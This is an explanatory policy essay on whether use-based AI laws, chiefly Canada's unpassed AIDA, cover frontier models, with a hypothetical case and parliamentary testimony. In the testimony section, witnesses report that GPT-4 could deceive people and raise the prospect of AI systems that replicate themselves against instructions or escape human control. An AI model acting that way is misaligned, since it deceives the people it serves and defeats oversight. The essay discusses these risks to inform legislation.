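# Whether National AI Laws Cover Frontier AI Systems

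## Use-based laws, frontier systems and five questions to ask of a bill

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Many of the national AI laws and bills that might apply to them are use-based, meaning that their duties depend on what someone uses an AI system for. Their drafters listed uses that could hurt people, such as hiring, lending, policing or medical diagnosis, and attached duties to those uses. A bill covers a system at a given moment if it would then impose a duty on someone with respect to that system. Because a frontier system has no single use, it can be hard to tell whether a use-based bill covers it.

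Some AI laws regulate applications, such as health care, others regulate a technology, such as generative AI, and some do both. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation that makes this distinction, places the European Union, Canada and Brazil in the mixed group. Readers can't tell much from a law's label about whether it covers frontier systems, so they have to check the text, which requires knowing a few technical terms.

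### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the product of training. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for legislators, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), describes training as an optimisation problem in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. The trained model can then process new data.

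An AI system is a model plus the parts that make it usable. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In 2023, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. EU law draws a similar distinction. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

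The distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters when a court or regulator has to decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because components added at the system level had elicited the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to the system, but the data may still have been embedded in the model, so the remedy may not have addressed the cause of the complaint. Sun and colleagues also found more definitions of AI systems and related terms (83) than of models (43) across official and academic documents.

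A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Researchers disagree about which models are at the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best available performance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential argument for special rules, includes highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under the one-year definition, a model leaves the frontier once it falls more than a year behind, even though it is as capable as before. A legislator worried about danger may still want the law to cover it.

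The developer is the company that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use. The EU usually calls the developer the "provider". Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, that term also covers a company that has somebody else build the model and markets it under its own name. One company can be both developer and deployer, and frontier companies often are.

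Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It is only a rough guide to capability, since better data and algorithms also improve a model. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP, a hundred trillion trillion operations, as a figure that perhaps no model had yet reached.

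### Why legislators began with lists of uses

There is a good case for regulating how AI is used. Predictive AI, which learns from past data to produce a score or recommendation, needs no statute when it chooses films for Netflix customers, but similar methods have done damage in hiring and health care. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recounts how Amazon built a recruitment tool that excluded women because it had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés, and how a health-care tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. These cases differ from the film recommendations in their setting. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who want rules for models, accept that the harm in a model's action may depend almost entirely on a context that its developer cannot see. For example, copywriting that is useful to a company is dangerous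 when propagandists use it.

Product-safety law already used this idea, since manufacturers have long had to show that a product is safe for the use they sell it for. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it followed that law and based high-risk status on a system's "intended purpose". The Act as adopted defines this as the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The 2021 proposal had two groups of high-risk systems: safety components of products that already needed an outside assessment, and stand-alone systems on a list. The Commission's examples include systems that assess whether a person can have a medical treatment, a job or a loan for a flat. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the product group still covers only AI that affects the safety of products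 which EU law already regulates.

Cost was also a factor. The Commission considered mandatory requirements for all AI regardless of risk, but rejected them in favour of rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, with up to €7,500 more for verification. Most respondents to its public consultation favoured a risk-based approach. A list of high-risk uses also lets developers of other systems, such as spam filters, see quickly that the high-risk requirements don't apply to them.

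But a list covers only systems whose risks have already materialised or are likely to do so in the near future, as the Commission openly said of its own list. The Commission could add new uses later, but only within areas the law had already named. That power would cover a new way of screening job applicants, but not a danger outside the named areas.

### Why a general-purpose model can fall outside the list

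The difficulty appeared within months. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in the product-safety sense, because its developer sells it for almost any use. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the European Union, the body in which EU governments negotiate laws, put forward a compromise draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added an article under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, and selling or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements. This was consistent with the logic of the original proposal, but it meant that the broader a system's abilities were, the more easily its developer could avoid the requirements. EU legislators later added rules for models.

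A defender of use-based law can reply that the law should regulate whoever applies the model. If a hospital uses a general assistant for diagnosis, that use is on the law's list and the hospital is easy to find. This approach works much less well for the severe risks that Anderljung and colleagues have in mind, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, because criminals and hostile governments do not apply for approval. Anderljung and colleagues also argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, that users keep discovering new ones after release, and that an intruder can steal a model before anyone has deployed it. Researchers disagree about how suddenly abilities emerge, but the argument holds as long as a developer may not know everything its model can do, which seems hard to deny given how often users have found out first. They conclude that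 rules for particular sectors are valuable but leave some of the gravest risks unaddressed.

In May 2025 the California committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" compared with the everyday harms of decision systems. That description is now outdated. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, and that the White House briefly explored government review of such models before release. This ability falls outside uses such as hiring, lending and diagnosis, and Mythos had it before any general release.

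By late 2026 frontier systems also write most of the code at leading developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress has clearly accelerated on several measures since 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared. The evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

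Companies first use much of this capability internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Internal systems may have fewer safeguards than the versions on sale and more access to private code, company servers and even the training of the next model. Yet many legal duties begin when a product enters the market. Kwon and Casper trace this to an assumption borrowed from product law, that development comes before use and the danger lies in use outside the company.

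### Five questions

To tell whether a bill covers frontier AI, a reader therefore has to check more than its list of uses. CSIS compared frontier laws and frameworks and found that they differ in which companies they bind, which models they cover, which risks they name and how much harm they count as a catastrophe. The work on internal deployment adds timing and the regulator's access to information to this list. Five questions cover all of these points.

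1. Does the definition include the system? A law about "AI systems" may not apply to a bare model that has no interface. Exclusions count as much as definitions. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, for instance, leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.

2. Does a category or trigger catch it? A trigger is the fact that brings a system under a duty: a listed use, an amount of training compute, a capability, or an official's decision to designate the system. A very broad definition is worth little if every duty in the bill then hangs on a list of uses.

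3. Do the duties apply at the relevant time, in the relevant place and to the relevant company? A duty that starts on the day of sale misses the months before it. A duty on deployers alone may leave the developer with nothing to do, although the developer knows most about the model and is often the only company able to change it. If the developer is abroad, the bill must say what connects it to the country.

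4. Do the duties address the risks of advanced capability? A bill can catch a frontier model and then ask only for a label on its output. That may be worthwhile, but it does nothing about cyberattacks. The US state bills that CSIS examined name cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI with little human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and most of them add loss of control over AI.

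5. Can an authority obtain information and intervene? Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do, whereas nuclear inspectors work on site. Brundage and colleagues make a related complaint about outside assessors, most of whom have to rely on public information and public products. The power to act also has to come early enough. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. No recall order could have collected those copies.

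A "no" to any of the questions on definition, trigger or reach means the bill does not cover the system at that moment, however strict its duties are. The questions about risks and powers matter once the bill covers the system, because its duties may still have no practical effect.

### The hypothetical case

The laws can be compared by applying each one to the same hypothetical case. A US company trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 FLOP. For three months, only its staff use the model, to write code and help with AI research. The company then sells access abroad, as a general assistant that answers questions and as an agent that operates other software to carry out tasks. The model's documentation names no particular purpose. The company also releases a smaller open-weight version, trained with about 5×10^24 FLOP, which anyone can download and run. The smaller model took about one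 sixtieth of the compute, so a law that classifies models by compute may treat the two quite differently.

The simplest use-based law imposes duties on AI systems for hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. It requires nothing during the three-month internal period. When the assistant and the agent go on sale, both probably count as AI systems, since, as the European Commission explains, an agent usually has some form of interface around its model. But the developer has named no listed use, so it still has no duty. When a foreign employer uses the agent to rank job applicants, the law applies, but only to that use. It does not cover another customer's use of the same agent to look for weaknesses in a power company's software, which is not a listed use. The small model is released to the public as a file of parameters with no interface. If the law follows the EU's distinction between models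 and systems, the file is not yet an AI system, and the developer and the regulator may not know who turns it into one.

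## Checking a list of uses: the text of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a use-based bill that the government rewrote while Parliament was studying it. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, together with a new privacy law, but Parliament never passed it. It is still useful to test because the 2022 text left the trigger undefined, and the 2023 amendments defined it with a list of uses and added a separate category for general-purpose systems.

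### The 2022 text

The 2022 text defined an AI system as a technological system that processed data "related to human activities" with at least some autonomy, using machine learning "or another technique", to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. This definition was broad, and according to Fasken's *Bill C-27 federal government releases amendments to Canada's proposed AI law* (2023), a law firm's commentary, it could have caught software that people don't usually call AI. It was also oddly narrow in one respect, since a model trained only on protein structures might not process data about human activities. A chatbot built on a frontier model clearly processes such data, so it passes the first check.

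The bill's text is not enough to complete the second check. Nearly all the duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which the bill defined as those that met criteria in regulations the government had not written. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), prepared for members of Parliament, describes the duties. A company had to work out whether its system was high-impact. If so, it had to identify and reduce the risks, monitor whether its measures worked, publish a plain-language description and notify the minister of any "material harm", another term that regulations were to define.

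*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) marks the later changes on the original text, so it shows how much of the 2022 version depended on regulations. Of the seven sections that imposed duties, six required companies to act "in accordance with the regulations", and the seventh applied only to high-impact systems. A legislator reading the bill in 2022 therefore could not have told whether it covered a frontier model.

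The government gave some hints in a companion document in March 2023. DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) reports that the factors it listed included risks to health and safety, effects on human rights, the severity of the harm and the scale of use. An assistant with millions of users might well have met them. The document's stated aim, quoted in Mondaq's *Canada publishes voluntary code of conduct on generative AI systems*, was to regulate "the most powerful uses of this technology", which is not quite the same as regulating the most powerful systems. According to The Logic's *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI*, internal documents went further and showed that the government planned to regulate large language models and other generative systems first if the bill passed, but neither this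 plan nor the companion document was binding.

The Act's definition of harm covered only individuals, who could be hurt in body or mind, lose money or have their property damaged. The risk duties also covered "biased output", meaning unjustified discrimination on grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act. Damage to a company, a government or a power grid counted only to the extent that it harmed individuals. The definition did not exclude a serious cyberattack, which would hurt many individuals, but it would have given a developer little reason to check whether people could lose control of the model. The 2023 amendments did not change this definition.

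The bill's regulatory part applied only to activities in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The whole Act excluded federal government institutions, as well as any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The cabinet could add other departments and agencies. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, notes that the Act would also not have applied to companies supplying AI to the defence and security bodies.

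Two criminal offences depended on neither regulations nor a list of uses, so they could apply to the developer of a frontier system. One was to use personal information to develop an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. The other was to make an AI system available while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious harm to a person or substantial damage to a person's property, or being reckless about this, if the harm or damage then occurred. A company could be fined up to the greater of C$25 million and 5% of its global revenue, and an individual could be imprisoned for up to five years less a day. But the second offence applied only after harm or damage had occurred, and neither offence required a developer to test a system.

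### What the minister proposed to change

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee a set of amendments with a guide to the reasons for them. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), wrote that the most consistent request from companies and parliamentarians had been for more clarity. The amendments therefore put a list of high-impact uses into the Act itself, in a schedule with seven classes:

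1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
2. decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order;
3. the use of biometric data to identify people (unless they consent to it to prove who they are) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which another law covers;
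6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
7. help for police officers in their law enforcement work.

A system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that its intended uses included something on this list. All seven classes concern uses in which a machine helps to judge, rank, watch or treat people. Scassa later pointed out that the list omitted risky industrial uses. It also omitted cyberattacks, weapons and AI research. If the amendments had stopped at this list, AIDA would have had the same gaps as the simplest use-based law.

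However, the amendments also defined a "general-purpose system" as an AI system designed for use, or for adaptation, "in many fields and for many purposes and activities", including ones nobody had thought of during development. A system did not need a listed use, a certain amount of compute or a particular capability to qualify. It could be both general-purpose and high-impact. The EU Council's 2021 draft took the opposite approach.

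A third new category was the "machine learning model", defined as "a digital representation of patterns identified in data". The amendments also redefined an AI system as a technological system that, "using a model, makes inferences" to generate output. The new definition followed new wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and removed the condition about human activities. Like EU law, the amended bill distinguished the model from the system that uses it.

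The amended bill placed duties on the person who makes a system available (roughly the developer) and the person who manages its operations (roughly the deployer). Some duties were clear from the text, but a large part depended on regulations the government never wrote.

| Who had the duty | What the text itself required | What regulations had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of any AI system that a person could mistake for a human | Tell the person promptly that it is AI | Nothing |
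| Developer of a general-purpose system, before first release | Test the safety measures; describe abilities, limits and risks; make best efforts to let people identify AI output; keep records | How to handle data, assess impacts and reduce risks; which human-oversight features to build in; who could act as outside assessor |
| Deployer of a general-purpose system | Stop it if it has caused serious harm or its safeguards against serious harm don't work | How to manage and test for risks, oversee the system and report incidents |
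| Developer of a model offered for a high-impact system | Prepare a model card, a short document about the model; keep records | What the card must contain; how to handle data and reduce bias |
| Developer of a high-impact system, before first release | Test the safety measures; keep records | How to assess impacts; standards of reliability; oversight features; contents of the manual |
| Deployer of a high-impact system | Stop it in the same cases as above; publish how people use it and what protects them | How to manage risks, oversee the system, collect feedback and report incidents |

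Developers and deployers of general-purpose and high-impact systems would also have needed a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training and risk policies, in line with regulations. The guide says the duty on models covers both harm and bias, but the clause mentions only bias. A company offering a model for use in hospital triage would have had to check its output for discrimination, but not for dangerous advice until regulations required it.

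The amendments strengthened enforcement. An AI and Data Commissioner could order a company to hand over its own assessment of whether its system was general-purpose or high-impact, but only if the company already offered or ran a system. If the Commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to, the Commissioner could enter its premises, copy data and test its models. The minister could order a company to shut down a general-purpose or high-impact system that posed a risk of "imminent and serious harm".

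### The government's defence and the voluntary code

In the guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada defended the list mainly by arguing that the cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation. The cabinet would first consider how severe the harm could be, who could be affected and whether another law already dealt with the problem. The department compared this approach with Canada's laws on hazardous products and the transport of dangerous goods, which also rely on schedules. The department left out the government's own use of AI because public bodies already had to follow the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and a directive on automated decisions. A private company selling a listed system to the police or the courts would still have had duties.

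The department justified the general-purpose category by saying that such systems pose risks "due to the scale at which they operate". Its main example was disinformation from synthetic text, images and video, which explains why the text required developers to make AI output identifiable but did not mention weapons or hacking. But the department also observed in the guide that companies encourage people to use general-purpose systems in ways that nobody anticipated, so safeguards built before release can't be enough and someone has to keep monitoring the systems afterwards. This partly addresses the problem Anderljung and colleagues raised about abilities that users discover late.

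In his covering letter, Champagne argued for passing the Act quickly. Without it, he wrote, AI would remain unregulated in many industries for years, and expectations would be hard to change once the technology was everywhere.

On 27 September 2023, two months before the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) announced a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* describes the code as a bridge to regulations under AIDA. Those regulations would address similar issues, and the public could comment on them before they took effect.

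According to the OECD's summary, *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026), the code has eighteen measures under six principles, such as safety, transparency and human oversight. Developers of systems open to the public also commit to measures including outside audits before release, watermarks on audio-visual content and a description of the training data. The code excludes narrow tools such as grammar checkers, but its examples of advanced systems include Llama, an open-weight model. In that respect it reached further than the amended bill. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) reports that more than 30 organisations had signed by November 2024, including Mastercard, the telecoms company TELUS and Cohere, which builds language models. But no company had to sign, so the code could not provide legal coverage.

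### The hypothetical case under both versions

Duties under the 2022 text could in principle have begun during the three months of internal use, before any sale, because regulated activities included designing and developing an AI system. But the hypothetical developer is in the United States, and the bill had no clause on foreign companies. In a 2024 guide published on Mondaq, the law firm Gowling WLG expected courts to require a "real and substantial connection to Canada", as they do under privacy law. A model used only by the company's American staff has no obvious connection. Even a laboratory in Toronto would have had no criteria for deciding whether its model was high-impact.

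The amendments widened this gap by design. They replaced the list of regulated activities with a rule that duties begin once somebody places a system on the market or puts it into use in the course of international or interprovincial trade. According to the guide, companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development.

There may have been a way around this in the amended text, which covered running a system "used in the course of international or interprovincial trade" and did not make the deployer's duties depend on an earlier release. If a Toronto laboratory's staff used a general-purpose system for three months to write software for sale abroad, a regulator could have argued that the laboratory was already a deployer. The laboratory would have cited the guide in response, and it's hard to say who would have won. The regulator's argument would not have applied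 to the American company.

Once Canadians can buy access to the assistant and the agent, both products have a connection to Canada. Both are AI systems under either definition. Under the 2022 text, however, nobody can say whether they are high-impact, so apart from the criminal offences, the developer has no duty that it could carry out.

Under the amended text, both are general-purpose systems. Leaving the purpose out of the documentation no longer helps the developer and probably makes the regulator's case easier. Before the first release, the developer has to consider every reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks, test whether its measures work and pay for an outside assessment. Without regulations, only the requirements for testing, the description, best efforts on identifying output and some of the record-keeping have much content.

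The assistant might also be high-impact. Its developer has named no listed use, but the test depended on which uses one may "reasonably" conclude are intended. For the health class, the guide gave the example of systems that offer health advice to Canadians over the internet, and many people ask general assistants about their symptoms. The department expected most developers to avoid the extra duties by blocking high-impact uses.

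**A Canadian employer ranks job applicants with the agent.** Employment is the first class on the amended list. Whether the employer has the duties of a high-impact deployer depends on whose intentions count, which the text didn't specify. If the employer's intentions count, the agent becomes high-impact when the employer sets it up for hiring. If only the developer's intentions count, a developer could avoid the category by not mentioning hiring, and the employer would have only the duties that come with a general-purpose system. The employer's use also has to fall within international or interprovincial trade. Buying the service from an American company probably helps to meet this requirement, but the bill didn't define the phrase.

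**Another customer looks for weaknesses in a power company's software.** The amended bill would have covered this use, although it is on no list and the simplest use-based law would have missed it. By 2026 any developer of a capable agent can foresee that customers will use it to find software flaws, so the assessment before release would have had to include this use. An attack that cut off heating in January would have met the bill's definition of harm because it would harm individuals. If serious harm followed, whoever ran the agent would have had to stop it and report to the Commissioner. The minister could have ordered a shutdown before that if the danger was imminent. But the text did not specify how good the assessment had to be, so until regulations arrived, a two-page memo might have satisfied it just as a thorough trial by security experts might have.

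**Release of the small open-weight model.** The amended bill had no compute threshold, so the model's smaller size makes no difference. The developer publishes a file of parameters, which looks like a machine learning model rather than an AI system. The general-purpose category contained only systems, and the duties on models applied only to a model offered "for incorporation into a high-impact system". A developer that offers the file to everyone for no particular purpose could therefore argue that it has no duties. If it added a chat interface to the download, the package would probably become a general-purpose system.

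Whoever builds on the file may have duties instead. A company that turns it into a triage tool and sells it across Canada has to make sure the model has a model card and measures covering training data and bias, whether or not the original developer prepared any of this. The guide presents this as a way to close gaps in the chain. It might work if the original developer publishes enough information, but a small company can't reconstruct how someone else collected the training data. A provincial hospital that builds the same tool only for its own wards could fall outside the bill because it sells nothing across a border.

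### How much to leave to regulations

Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at the firm McCarthy Tétrault, wrote the most detailed critique of the amended text. He argued that it still left every essential decision to the government. Parliament would approve duties to assess, mitigate and oversee, and officials would later decide what those words meant, with no principles in the Act to guide them. The guide narrowed the list somewhat, but it had no legal force. The factors for adding a class did not apply to the existing classes, and the cabinet only had to consider them, so it could add a use that posed little danger or that another law already regulated.

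Sookman also thought the triggers were far too wide. A system could fall into a listed class without posing any risk of harm, and the word "services" could cover anything from insurance to online shopping. The general-purpose category had no tiers, so a small company with a translation tool might have the same duties as a frontier developer. *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*, his 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, contrasted this with the EU, which reserves its heavier duties for the most capable or widely used models, and with a US executive order aimed at models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The paper recommended that Canada wait.

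Some of his examples seem stretched. He counted recommendation tools for online shops as general-purpose systems, and it is hard to see how a tool that recommends shoes is designed for "many fields". But the objection about tiers is good, and it should also worry people who want strict rules for frontier systems. A regulator that has to supervise every translation tool and voice assistant has less time for the few models that could do great damage.

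Sookman objected that employment, health care and many services are largely provincial matters, so a federal law regulating them under the trade power would invite a constitutional challenge. The duties for general-purpose systems seem less exposed to this challenge, because selling a frontier assistant from California to every province is clearly international trade.

There is still a good case for delegation. The government introduced AIDA in June 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A detailed statute written that summer would have been out of date by the end of the year. Although the 2022 text specified little, it allowed the government to write criteria based on compute or capability and so cover frontier models without another vote. The amendments gave the cabinet a narrower power, since it could add only classes of *uses* to the schedule. It could have added searching for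 software vulnerabilities, but not training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The amended bill left the government more freedom over general-purpose systems. Regulations could require any further measures before release, and another clause let them treat different categories of system differently. The government could have used these powers to demand dangerous-capability tests from the largest developers and almost nothing from a translation company, which would have created the tiers that Sookman complained were missing. It could also have made no such regulations, or demanded more from the translation company than from the largest developers, and Parliament would have had no say in the choice.

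Sookman proposed adding general principles like those in a British bill, such as safety, transparency and fairness. These would probably have constrained ministers very little, since ministers can claim that almost any regulation promotes safety. A better remedy would have been for the Act itself to require testing the most capable systems for named dangers, and leave the thresholds and test methods to regulations.

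The delegation was harder to accept because the department that promotes Canada's AI industry would also have written most of the rules. Critics had raised this conflict of interest, and the minister's guide acknowledged it. The amendments gave the Commissioner investigative powers, but the Commissioner remained an official of the same department, and the minister kept the power to order a shutdown.

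### The end of the bill

The House of Commons had approved the bill in principle and sent it to committee in April 2023, seven months before the amendments appeared. The committee finished its hearings and began clause-by-clause review of Bill C-27 on 8 April 2024, according to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) shows that the bill was still in committee when the session ended on 6 January 2025. Prorogation, the formal end of a session, cancels unfinished government bills, and MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that a new Parliament would have to start again with a new bill. The voluntary code continued, although the regulations it was supposed to lead to were no longer coming. In March 2025 the government announced six new signatories and a guide for managers of AI systems, according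 to National Law Review's *Canada announces refreshed advisory council* (2025).

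## What witnesses told Canada's Parliament about AIDA

The House of Commons industry committee held hearings on AIDA between December 2023 and February 2024, after the minister had published his amendments. Researchers and campaigners concerned with advanced AI told members that the bill would miss the most dangerous systems, while large technology companies said it covered far too much. Both complaints could be true, because a bill can burden a translation tool and still miss a model trained to write malware.

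Testimony is uneven evidence. Members choose the witnesses, and each witness gets five minutes for an opening statement, followed by short rounds of questions. Other business also took up time. The transcript that the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) published for 29 January 2024 begins partway through an argument about mobile phone bills, which the committee had suspended on 11 January, and ends with another one. Many witnesses also had something at stake. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to AI models, and Jérémie Harris had co-founded an AI safety company. Anyone can check a claim about the bill's wording against the text, but members had to take forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do largely on trust. Readers in late 2026 can compare some of those forecasts with events.

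### Dangerous capabilities

Harris, of Gladstone AI, testified on 5 December 2023 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 101*, 2023). He warned that a law based on the risks of current systems would probably fail, because nobody can predict which abilities will appear when developers use more compute. He said that even OpenAI's researchers had not known GPT-4 would be able to deceive people or find security flaws. He wanted AIDA to forbid training above a certain level of compute until the developer could prove that the model would lack certain dangerous capabilities.

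It is hard to see how a developer could prove this before training if, as Harris had just said, nobody can predict what will emerge. Taken literally, his proposal was close to a ban on larger models. A developer might have met the condition by training in stages and testing the model after each stage, but the law would have had to allow for that.

On 29 January, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, director of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, suggested a smaller change. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he recommended that the schedule of high-impact uses also list capabilities. He considered some capabilities "dangerous by default", such as a system's ability to improve itself without human help or make a thousand copies of itself on somebody else's computer. His organisation wanted the law to ban or regulate such capabilities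 as well as high-risk uses.

Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal computer scientist and one of the most cited in the world, made a similar proposal a week later. He asked the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology to add national security risks and threats to society to the high-impact categories (*INDU Committee Meeting*, 2024). His examples were systems that criminals could easily adapt to design cyberattacks or weapons, systems that manipulate people at least as well as humans do, and systems that replicate themselves against their instructions.

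All three were right about the wording. The amended schedule listed no capabilities, and the bill banned no kind of model in advance. The nearest equivalent to a ban was the minister's power to order a shutdown. The cabinet could change the schedule by regulation, but it could add only further uses, so the schedule was less flexible than Tessari L'Allié suggested. Adding a capability such as self-replication would have required another vote in Parliament.

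The general-purpose category filled part of this gap, and Bengio and Tessari L'Allié welcomed it. Bengio said that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused, and that stricter rules for them would encourage developers to build specialised systems, which are usually more innocuous. A system that reads X-rays fits that description, but a small model trained only to write malware does not, and it would have fallen almost entirely outside the amended bill because it isn't designed for many fields and malware isn't on any of the bill's lists.

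Todd Bailey was chief intellectual property officer at Scale AI, a Canadian organisation that supports industrial AI projects. He told the committee on 29 January that the focus on general-purpose technology was "a little bit misguided", because smaller models could cause some of the same harms or even worse ones. He meant this as a criticism of rules for large models, but he had also found a real gap in the text. The list of capabilities that Tessari L'Allié wanted would have been one way to fill it.

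Bailey also objected to compute thresholds. He predicted that developers would stay just below the line, just as liquor shops gather at the border of a county that bans alcohol. AIDA had no threshold, so his objection applied to what Harris and Bengio wanted to add rather than to the bill itself.

### Open-weight release and the development phase

Harris said he read AIDA as allowing him to train a model that designs and carries out crippling malware attacks and publish it for anyone to download. He thought this should be illegal if publishing instructions for a biological weapon was illegal.

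Harris was nearly right about the amended text. Like the hypothetical small model, his model would have been a bare file of parameters, which the duties on models did not cover. Even adding an interface would not have made it a general-purpose or high-impact system, because he had built it only for malware. He could still have gone to prison for the offence of knowingly or recklessly making a dangerous AI system available, but only once the harm had occurred, and his lawyers would have argued that a bare file is not a system. Tessari L'Allié also pointed out that the bill applied only to systems made available in the course of trade, which might not include a free download.

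Other witnesses described what a broad rule on open release would harm. Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI strategy at the research organisation CIFAR, said that developers release much of their AI openly and that valuable new products come from it. Bailey noted that there were already hundreds of open-source language models, often from people and small companies with no legal department. These are good reasons to keep such a rule narrow, but they don't justify publishing Harris's malware model. A rule that applied only to models shown in testing to have dangerous capabilities would not have affected most open releases.

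Harris, Tessari L'Allié and Bengio all wanted duties to begin before release. Harris argued that foreign governments and others may try to steal a powerful model as soon as its developer starts to build it, and that accidents and loss of control become more likely as the model gains abilities during training. Bengio wanted developers to register a system and show that it was safe before they finished training it.

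They were right about the amended bill, which dropped the 2022 text's coverage of design and development. Tessari L'Allié understood why the government wanted to let companies do research without legislation. But he thought the most advanced systems should be an exception, because someone could steal or misuse them as soon as they existed.

Jean-François Gagné, who had founded the Canadian company Element AI, said many Canadians already trained their models in the United States, where Canadian rules did not reach them. That might limit what such a duty could achieve. Bengio partly accepted the point when a member asked whether the bill would stop criminals. He answered that it would make legitimate Canadian companies protect their systems, but criminals could still use systems built elsewhere, so Canada also needed treaties.

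A Canadian rule on development would also not apply to the hypothetical American developer during its three months of internal use, unless the rule covered foreign developers who planned to sell in Canada.

### Harm to society and a registry of large models

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, supported the bill but said it focused on harm to individuals and neglected financial instability, election interference and threats to national security. She wanted the definition of "high-impact" to include any AI likely to cause such systemic harms, in any field.

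The journalist Erica Ifill had made a similar complaint in December about harm to marginalised communities. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, said that if a company's hiring software is biased, a rejected applicant can hardly ever prove that the bias was why they didn't get the job, although it may be easy to see in the results for the whole group. He proposed adding harm to groups and to democracy to the definition.

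They were right that the definition of harm covered only individuals, but many systemic events would still have counted because they also harm individuals. A market crash, for instance, costs people money. Bias had its own provision, as Cofone acknowledged. The definition was weakest on election interference, which may not cause any single voter the kind of harm it covered.

The schedule covered one systemic problem, although Hadfield suggested that it dealt only with individual harms. One of its classes was the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms. Rachel Curran, head of public policy for Meta in Canada, told the committee on 7 February that officials had described this class as a measure against misinformation. She asked Parliament to debate the matter in a separate bill on online harms (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 109*,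 2024), and she may have been right that it belonged there.

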